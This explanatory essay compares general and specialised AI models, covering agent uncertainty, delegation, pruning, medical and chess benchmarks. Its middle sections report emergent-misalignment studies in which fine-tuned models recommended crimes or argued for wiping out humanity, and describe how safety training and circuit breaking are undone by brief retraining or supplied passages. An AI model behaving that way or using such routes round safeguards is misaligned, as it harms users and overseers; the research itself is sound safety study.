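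A world model offers a better signal, because the agent can compare its predictions with what happens. Suppose it predicts that an hour of heating will warm a room by 2 °C, and such predictions are usually right to within 0.3 °C. If the room warms by only 0.2 °C, the error is 1.8 °C, six times that margin. The burner may have failed, or somebody may have opened a window or moved the sensor, but the agent can tell that its model no longer fits without knowing the cause.

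This works only for changes that affect something the agent predicts. A forged invoice that looks like every other invoice produces no surprise, and the rattle of a failing pump produces none if the network encodes it the same way as the hum of a healthy boiler.

### Knowing when to ask

An agent that notices it is unsure still has to decide whether to ask someone. If a question costs the owner €5 of time and a wrong action costs €200, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2.5%. If a wrong action costs €10, it should ask only when that chance is above 50%. To apply either threshold, the agent needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

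*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests a related skill with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a model may decline to answer any question. The researchers work for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which published "hallucination rates" from the test in October and November 2026.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
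| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The name is misleading, because 59% is not the share of all answers that were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. It may also depend on effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort, but the firm also revised its questions in October, which could explain some of the difference.

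A low rate doesn't make a model the best choice. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, but a model that knows very little can achieve this by declining nearly every question. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, 67, which is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. It answers 79% correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% are partly right or declined. Its rate is therefore about 57%, because wrong answers make up 12 of the 21 percentage points it doesn't get right.

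An imaginary cautious model gets 40 questions in 100 right, gets 2 wrong and declines 58. Each of those 58, like each of Fable's 9 partial or declined answers, counts as a question to the owner. If mistakes cost €200 and questions €5, Fable costs €2,445 per hundred decisions and the cautious model €690. If mistakes cost only €10, Fable costs €165 and the cautious model €310. Fable could therefore be the better model for answering the tenants' everyday questions but the worse one for operating the valves.

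The test covers recall of facts, which an agent can often look up. Judging whether the instruction "keep people comfortable" permits it to move a meeting is a different skill, and an agent that handles factual questions well may still lack it.

### What people delegate

The most detailed figures on delegation come from the AI companies' own staff, who have better access to agents than anyone else and more reason to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. Researchers mostly had agents write code, but increasingly also had them solve technical problems and monitor experiments. They delegated very little high-level planning. A person stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

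OpenAI's next report came in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. Within that average, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run trained models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data of this kind to estimate 80% horizons for real work. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam calculates that horizons on METR's scale would be 33 and 41 times as long. Those multiples are uncertain, because Naam inferred the METR values from a different index of model ability, and some of the tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible for anyone. It is still believable that horizons are shorter for real work, because METR's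 tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and its first paper found that agents did much worse on messier tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

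### Taking over again

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better agents may make this worse. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. People are bad at watching, because even a motivated observer can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when the plant is behaving strangely.

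Suppose the office agent handles 20 jobs a week. If it needs help with one in ten, the manager steps in about twice a week and stays familiar with the boiler, the tariff and how the agent usually behaves. If it needs help with one in a thousand, she steps in about once a year, probably on the coldest night, to deal with a fault the agent couldn't solve. Bainbridge advised letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, giving them regular practice on a simulator.

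## Building a narrow system from scratch or from a general one

A general agent is hard to leave unsupervised partly because it can do so many things, so an owner who only wants the heating run might prefer a system that can do nothing else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that developers rarely build narrow systems from scratch. The strongest system in almost any field is now a general one (chess is an exception), and most specialised language models start as general models. They asked whether developers can build a strong specialised system without first building a general one.

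### A skill that networks learned only as part of a mixture

The test uses *parity*, which is whether the number of ones in a string of ones and zeros is odd or even. Each input has *control bits*, which specify the task, and *task bits*. The answer to each task is the parity of only some of the task bits. Suppose the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1. Task A depends on the first and fourth, and task B on the second and sixth.

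| Control bits | Task | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | A | 1, 1 | Even |
| 0 1 | B | 0, 1 | Odd |
| 1 1 | A and B combined | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Odd |

The network sees only inputs and correct answers, so it has to discover which positions matter.

The experiment had 64 task bits and four simple tasks that depended on four bits each, so the combined task depended on 16. In one version, the training examples were split equally among the four simple tasks and the combined task. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. In the other version, every example came from the combined task, and none of the 40 networks learned it within two billion examples.

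Parity is hard to learn because a partly correct solution does no better than chance. A network that uses 15 of the 16 positions and ignores the last is still right only half the time, so training provides almost no signal that the network is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose the combined task's 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose the four positions for a simple task. Once a network can do the four simple tasks, it can do the combined task by computing the parity of their answers.

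Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer computes the simple parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than those with one, and more of them succeeded (27 of 40, compared with 19). Widening the single layer to give the networks about as many weights as the two-layer ones didn't help. But the suggested division between layers can't be the whole explanation, because training on the simple parities also helped the single-layer networks, which had no second layer to combine them.

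In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) describe language models similarly, using a mathematical model in which a network acquires an advanced skill only after all its prerequisites. They assume this ordering, so the model doesn't show how many real skills depend on one another this way.

Michaud and colleagues call the parity task "fairly contrived" and say that developers can train narrow systems from scratch in many fields. For example, a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from large amounts of text, and AlphaZero's chess network trained only on chess.

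All the helpful examples in the experiment were parts of the harder task, so the result also supports less breadth than it might seem to. A system that finds faults in boilers may need arithmetic, reading and some physics, but the experiment gives no reason to think it needs Roman history. In practice, though, nobody has a list of the parts of a skill like giving legal advice. Training on nearly everything is a way to include those parts without knowing what they are.

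### Training a general model further, or copying it

A developer who already has a general model can train it further on a narrower task, which is called *fine-tuning*. A common method freezes the original weights and adds a few new ones. Instead of changing a matrix *W* of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, training adjusts two thin matrices, *B* (4,096 × 16) and *A* (16 × 4,096), and the layer computes

output = *Wx* + *BAx*,

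where *x* is the layer's input. The thin matrices have 131,072 weights between them, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues used this method in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) to turn three general models into detectors of spam and phishing emails. They trained one version of each model on emails from the energy company Enron, and another on a mixture of Enron emails, a more varied collection and recent phishing attacks. The scores below combine the share of a model's alarms that were correct with the share of bad emails it caught. A perfect score is 1.

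| Model | Enron emails, before | After Enron training | Mixed emails, before | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Llama's scores of 0.66 on the mixed emails and 0.78 on Enron emails come from different test sets, so the drop doesn't show that broader training harmed it, though Bobe and colleagues take it as a sign that Llama failed to cope with varied data. Comparing the models is more informative. Gemma started below Llama on the mixed emails and finished far above it after the same training, so the choice of general model can matter a great deal even for a narrow job.

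*Distillation* trains a small network, the student, to copy a large one, the teacher. An ordinary label tells the student only that a picture shows a 4. The teacher might give 90% to 4, 9% to 9 and 1% to everything else, which also tells the student that this 4 looks a little like a 9. The student's loss is

Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each possible answer and *q* is the student's. It is zero only when the two agree on every answer. The student can be narrow from the start, because the developer chooses which examples it sees, but it has to learn everything from those examples.

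### Removing parts of a network

*Pruning* starts with the general network and deletes parts of it. Michaud's team scored each unit by how much the loss on the target task changed when it was removed, then deleted the units with the lowest scores. Where testing every unit would have taken too long, they estimated the change from the slopes of the loss. They then trained the remaining network on the target task to recover lost performance.

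In the team's first realistic test, the target task was recognising handwritten even digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 units and an accuracy of 98.7%. Pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch to produce a smaller network with 97% accuracy. It could also produce such networks with fewer than 25 hidden units, which the other methods didn't do reliably.

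The second test started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and the target task was predicting Python code. Pruning followed by retraining again needed much less data than training a new network of the same size, whether or not the new network had a larger Llama model as its teacher. The comparison doesn't count the training of the original general model, so it suits someone who already has one. The team didn't tune the training settings for each network size, so it calls the result tentative.

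Then the team deleted parts of the language model at random. This did more damage at first than deleting the parts with the lowest scores, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, both versions lost half their units and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. When the version pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned version was at 1.301.

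If the network kept its knowledge of Python in a separate set of units, choosing the right ones should have given a lasting advantage. The knowledge is probably spread across many units that also have other uses, as in the recurrent networks that used the same units in different combinations for different tasks. But inaccurate scores may also partly explain why the advantage didn't last. For units, the estimated scores agreed fairly well with the measured effects of deletion, with a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale. For channels, the correlation was only 0.05, so deleting them by score was probably close to deleting them at random.

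Skills that share units are also hard to remove. The team trained parity networks on two unrelated combined tasks and pruned them as far as possible while keeping one. In many of them, a little retraining brought back some of the other task. Training with a penalty before pruning worked better:

loss = task loss + *λ* × Σ √(sum of the squares of a unit's weights),

where the sum Σ runs over all units and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Because every unit adds to the loss unless all its weights are zero, training shuts down whole units that the wanted task can do without. In the parity network that the team examined most closely, the unwanted task could not be recovered afterwards at any level of pruning. The team didn't check whether its pruned digit and Python networks had lost their other skills.

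### What a specialised model still contains

An owner can instruct a general model to discuss only heating, or fine-tune it on heating manuals. Both change what the model usually does without deleting what it learned about chemistry or law. The thin-matrix method leaves all the original weights unchanged.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, and that a little more training can revive an ability the wrapper hides. A few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo attempts to train models not to reveal dangerous knowledge. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the network's internal activity on hazardous subjects. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien's team trained the protected model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.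 If a heating adviser is built on a general model, anyone who can get past its instructions or retrain it can therefore still use the model's general abilities.

### One bad habit with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model sometimes recommended crimes, praised dictators or argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

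The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide because nobody chose those questions after seeing the answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the misalignment did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as teaching material.

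Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect as bad code by training models on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and mathematics. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect, but training on correct advice on the same subjects did not.

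Models differ enormously in how strongly they react. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data. Their score is

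(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a model whose rate of bad answers rises from 10% to 55% scores 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost general ability, which can make answers look worse, and the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of the Qwen model.

Insecure code, the original trigger, produced an average rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions in the eight models Domingues and colleagues studied, although it raised the score for discrimination by 0.18. None of these models has more than about 70 billion weights, so the zero is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that large models are more susceptible. However, Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link between size and susceptibility among their eight models.

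### Why the habit spreads

Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved. One popular explanation is that models learn what villains are like from ordinary text, and training on bad answers makes them respond like one. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers.

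*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause the effect, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) located such a pattern in a 14-billion-weight model before any harmful training. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. It also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer can teach the habit without the misalignment.

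Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation. Using the model from before fine-tuning, they measured how far its encoding of each test question lay from the average encoding of the training questions. The closer the question, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the effect by about half.

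Li's team also tested whether misaligned models share a single pattern. They extracted the "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%. This is good evidence against a universal pattern. But distance from the training data still doesn't explain why examples of bad code should teach a model to recommend crimes instead of writing bad code, so there may be some truth in both accounts.

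Stopping training earlier may prevent much of the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of training on insecure code afterwards with about 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about such quick repairs in *An Emergent Mirage*, because the rapid recovery in their experiments largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Anyone who fine-tunes a specialist should therefore also test it on subjects outside its job.

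### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A developer who never wants a model to know a subject can leave it out of pre-training. O'Brien's team did this with harmless biology, as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the text and some without the documents that a filter had flagged. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A less strict filter used a small classifier to re-examine some of the flagged documents. The filtered models knew much less about the missing subject, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

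This ignorance was much harder to undo than a wrapper. The filtered models substantially resisted the team's attempts to teach them the missing material, which used up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier protections had withstood less than a tenth of that training. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either.

The models could still use the missing facts through in-context learning when a passage in the input supplied them, so filtering offers little protection if an agent can look the subject up. Circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood both those passages and further training together. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps are not many for a determined attacker, who might have more trouble finding good training text than paying for the computation.

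Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, removing stories about villains would not reliably prevent emergent misalignment.

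Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can preserve more of the useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens this way, which reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did but harmed other abilities less. The method became more effective as models grew. For the largest, it multiplied the computation needed to make the same progress on medical text by 7,000.

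Filtering one subject out of the training data still produces a general model, but with little knowledge of that subject. To make a specialist this way, a developer would have to remove nearly all text outside the specialty, and the model might then lack simpler skills that it needs. Even text that looks useless may be worth keeping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computation, models did best without any filter for quality. That study was about general performance, so it isn't evidence against removing a dangerous subject, but it does suggest that narrowing the training text won't necessarily make a better model.

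### Many skills or one method

Michaud and colleagues leave open what a general model's ability consists of. If it is a large collection of separate skills, each with its own mechanism, a developer should be able to transfer the few that a job requires into a small network and get a specialist as capable as the original. If it comes instead from one method that the model applies to everything, there would be no separate skill to extract, and a narrow system as strong as a general one could be very hard to build.

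The small recurrent networks with shared motifs suggest something in between, because a specialist extracted from one would have to keep every motif its task depends on. A system that reads digits may need very little of the original model, while one that runs an office building could need most of it, because that job involves manuals, tariffs, complaints and faults nobody has seen before.

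## Specialists and generalists tested on the same tasks

If a demanding job needs most of a general model's abilities, a specialised product should have trouble beating general models at it. Medicine offers the most direct tests, because researchers can put the same questions to general models and to commercial AI tools built for doctors. The results so far conflict.

### Medical tools against general models

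In a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 questions from each of two public tests. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench scores written answers against criteria set by doctors.

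| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On MedQA, the scores of Claude and OpenEvidence differed by only three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The HealthBench gaps are too large to be chance, but a panel of three AI models graded the answers, and the test comes from OpenAI, whose model scored highest. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a report on the dispute that followed, peer reviewers also objected that general models may have been trained on the questions and answers from both tests.

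Oermann's team responded by adding 100 questions that doctors had asked an AI system at work. Twelve clinicians, three per answer, rated the answers for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had written them. The general models again beat both medical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results. These ratings are the study's best evidence, since the questions are much less likely to have leaked. However, Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that such ratings favour general models because those models write more fluently.

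OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It says the researchers had asked for access to its software for a competing hospital system, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal requires.

Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reported the opposite result. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions, with each doctor judging questions from his or her own specialty. A system's score is

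(comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons.

OpenEvidence scored +24.7% on accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. Answer length explains some of these differences. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system had a positive accuracy score when its answer was the longer one.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and paid the doctors. About 1% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. Familiarity with the product can't fully explain its win, because doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin. OpenEvidence also came first on a sample of HealthBench questions.

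Feng and colleagues then asked the three general models to judge the same pairs. All three tended to agree with the doctors on the best system but not on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. These results are a reason to trust the HealthBench scores in the first study less, although that study's AI judges worked differently.

The source of the questions may matter more than any of this. Oermann's team took questions from an institution's ChatGPT service, and Feng's team took them from OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each study used questions that suited the system that performed best.

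Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,536 new items in Chinese for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* and tested eight general models and two medical systems on them. All ten systems scored between 97.5% and 99.7% on questions about what the guidelines recommend, so recall no longer separates them. Each harder item was either a patient case with a stated question or a laboratory report from which the system had to identify the problem itself. The scores below are shares of the available points, and an answer containing a dangerous error earned none.

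| System | Type | Cases with a question | Laboratory reports | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | Medical | 0.658 | 0.374 | 0.563 |
| OpenEvidence | Medical | 0.363 | 0.447 | 0.449 |
| Kimi-K3 | General | 0.442 | 0.345 | 0.446 |

The two medical systems came first and second overall, but OpenEvidence was only 0.003 ahead of Kimi-K3 and ranked seventh on the cases with a stated question. It was also the only system the team used through its website. On the laboratory reports, the ten systems earned 77% of the points for spotting the relevant findings but only 16% of those for recommending what to do. Zhao and colleagues warn against generalizing from two products to all medical systems.

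Average scores can also hide whether a system's mistakes lean towards caution or risk. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026), when the product misjudged how urgently patients needed care, it tended to be too cautious. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for the public, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies.

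### Is OpenEvidence a specialist?

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced Darwin, a model for difficult cases. It answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, or two, five and six mistakes. The models made so few mistakes that the test can hardly rank them. The questions are also public, and the company ran the test itself. In 2025 OpenEvidence had already reported a perfect score on a sample licensing exam from a data set that researchers published in 2023.

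Scores can differ more on harder tests. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports OpenEvidence's own figures for Darwin, which scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA and 87.2% on NOHARM, ahead of the general models the company tested on both. Outsiders have to apply for access to Darwin, so these results are difficult to check.

The company doesn't disclose which model its products are built on. It says it has licensed cancer-treatment guidelines, is adding a hospital's database of tumour mutations, and has a separate agent for cancer questions. Its three other new models take about five seconds, 30 seconds and five minutes to answer, and the company says they differ in reasoning time and depth of search. A general language model with medical training, a good search system and licensed sources would fit this description as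 well as a model that knows only medicine.

The medical studies therefore compare products, and a win for OpenEvidence could come from its sources, its training or a layout that suits doctors. None of them gave a general model the same licensed sources to test whether a gap remained. Feng's team let the general models search the web, which only partly evens out the sources.

In The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, the oncologist Ido Wolf writes that restricting models to chosen literature and guidelines did not reliably improve their answers about cancer treatment, and sometimes made them worse. He gives no figures, and restricting a model to certain sources differs from giving it extra ones.

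### Scientific images and biological sequences

Some science models were trained differently from general models. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,116 questions for *Science Edge Evaluation* about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The model has to read evidence such as a spectrum, a gel image or a diffraction pattern, and draw only the conclusions that the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialised model scored 29.0%.

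The size of the gap is less informative than it looks, because all four specialised models are from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern family. The researchers work mostly for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were in the test, although a Google model scored highest. Claude models declined some questions about viruses, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer, which slightly lowers the general-purpose models' average.

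One of the four specialists is Intern-S1-Pro, though its developers present it as a successful generalist. It has a trillion weights and learned from both general text and scientific data. In a case study, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares it with a smaller model built for biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. Both models learned from the same underlying biological data. Across 21 tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and the biology model averaged 39.24. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on 17 of the tasks.

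Two tasks account for almost half of that lead. The larger model scored 78.14 at predicting how brightly a protein glows, against the biology model's 2.57, and 72.70 at classifying enzymes, against 19.79. Without those two tasks, the average lead falls from 13 points to 8. But the biology model was well ahead at identifying families of RNA, with 63.09 against 34.50.

The comparison can't show that breadth caused the improvement, because the better model was also far larger and used a more fluently worded version of the data. The developers also found that mixing scientific and general data could cause interference, which they reduced by putting a different instruction before each kind during training.

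GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are very strong general models, but they scored badly on some kinds of data.

| Test | Material | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instruction | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Mol-Instructions | Molecules and proteins | 48.8 | 12.3 | 34.6 |
| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| MSEarth-MCQ | Earth-science figures | 65.2 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
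| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |

On biological sequences, the small specialist scored 39, well above both of the famous general models but below a general model trained on the same data. Training on the right data seems to matter more here than whether a model is a specialist or a generalist. On figures and photographs, which resemble the training data of every large model, the specialist's advantage disappears or reverses.

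The way data enter the network also matters. Intern-S1-Pro has a component for raw signals, such as brain recordings and animal calls, that adjusts to each signal's sampling rate. It scored 88.3 on one biology task, while general models that received the numbers as text or as a picture scored at most 17.9. The general models were small or old ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the best current models might do considerably better.

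### Three jobs with one table of records

A table of building records might have a row for each day and columns for the weather, occupancy and heat demand. An engineer might want to predict tomorrow's demand, fill in readings from a broken sensor, or generate realistic imaginary days to test a controller on. *One Table, Many Queries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares sets of three specialist models, one for each job, with single models that can do all three. The whole benchmark covers 56 data sets and 46 methods.

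The winner depended on whether the team measured fidelity or utility. *Fidelity* means that generated rows have the same statistics as real ones and that filled-in values match the true values. *Utility* means that the generated or completed data are good enough to train a predictor. The team ranked each system on each of the three jobs, then compared its worst ranking with the specialist set's worst ranking.

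| Measure | Data sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, numbers | 11 | The specialist set beat every general model |
| Fidelity, categories | 3 | The specialist set beat every general model |
| Utility | 26 | Two general models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, clearly beat the specialist set |

These results are consistent because a model can learn that cold weekdays need more heat, which is enough to make useful predictions, without reproducing exactly how often each temperature occurs. The team publishes its code under the name LimiX, and LimiX-2 was one of the general models tested, but it had neither of the two clear wins.

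A second experiment tested the effect of breadth directly. The team trained five types of model on every combination of the three jobs, using five data sets and three repetitions, or 525 systems in total. Within each type, the amount of training stayed the same. Training on a job was by far the best way to improve at it. Adding training on generating rows also tended to help with filling gaps and, on most measures, with prediction, but the effects varied between types of model. Two kinds of training that each helped separately often added less when combined. This is weak evidence for transfer, and it suggests that a general model should still be trained on each job it will have to do.

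### Chess without an engine

Specialists lead generalists most clearly in chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* states that Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". It also describes Game Arena, a platform for matches between language models.

In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the position and the moves so far as text and must write its next move. It gets no chess program and no list of legal moves, and it loses the game after four illegal attempts at one move. Each pair of models played 40 games. Among models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating, 1325, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The weakest model's rating is set to zero, so these numbers can't be compared with ordinary chess ratings. Analysis with Stockfish showed that the models played about equally well in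 the early moves and differed more in the middle of the game, where known openings no longer help.

Newer models play better. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 2243 on the website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the level of a strong club player. That rating came from only 13 games, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 after 61 games, and Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1867 after 11. The search-free chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached 2895 in fast online games. If the two rating scales matched, which they do only roughly, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about one point in every 44 games against the transformer.

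That transformer is far smaller than the leading language models, so its advantage comes from its chess data. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that extra training on chess also helped a language model with eight billion weights play nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. The same paper found no language model that could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, but several language models now rank above it.

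One of those, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct from 2023, has a rating of 1643, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out almost three years later. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* points out that the older model predicts the next move directly, without reasoning about it. Its training data may have included more written records of games than later models' did, but OpenAI has not published the details.

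The tests banned tools, and they show that general models are poor substitutes for a chess engine under that condition. An agent with a computer could run Stockfish and play at Stockfish's level.

### Mathematics after the specialised provers

A chess program can practise without human examples because the rules determine who won. *Lean*, a language for writing proofs, makes a similar check possible in mathematics. Its small core program checks each step against the rules of logic and accepts or rejects the proof.

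Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by having it attempt huge numbers of formal proofs in Lean. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a second specialist, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. The problems differed from those of 2024, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but in one year general models went from much weaker than the specialists to exceeding their result.

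In 2026 general models moved on to open research problems. Wolf mentions one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's distance problems, which OpenAI's general system helped to solve by connecting ideas that had seemed unrelated. This suggests why breadth might be more useful in mathematics than in chess. Every chess game uses the same board and pieces, but a proof about distances between points may need a method from algebra or number theory that nobody thought to include in a specialist's training.

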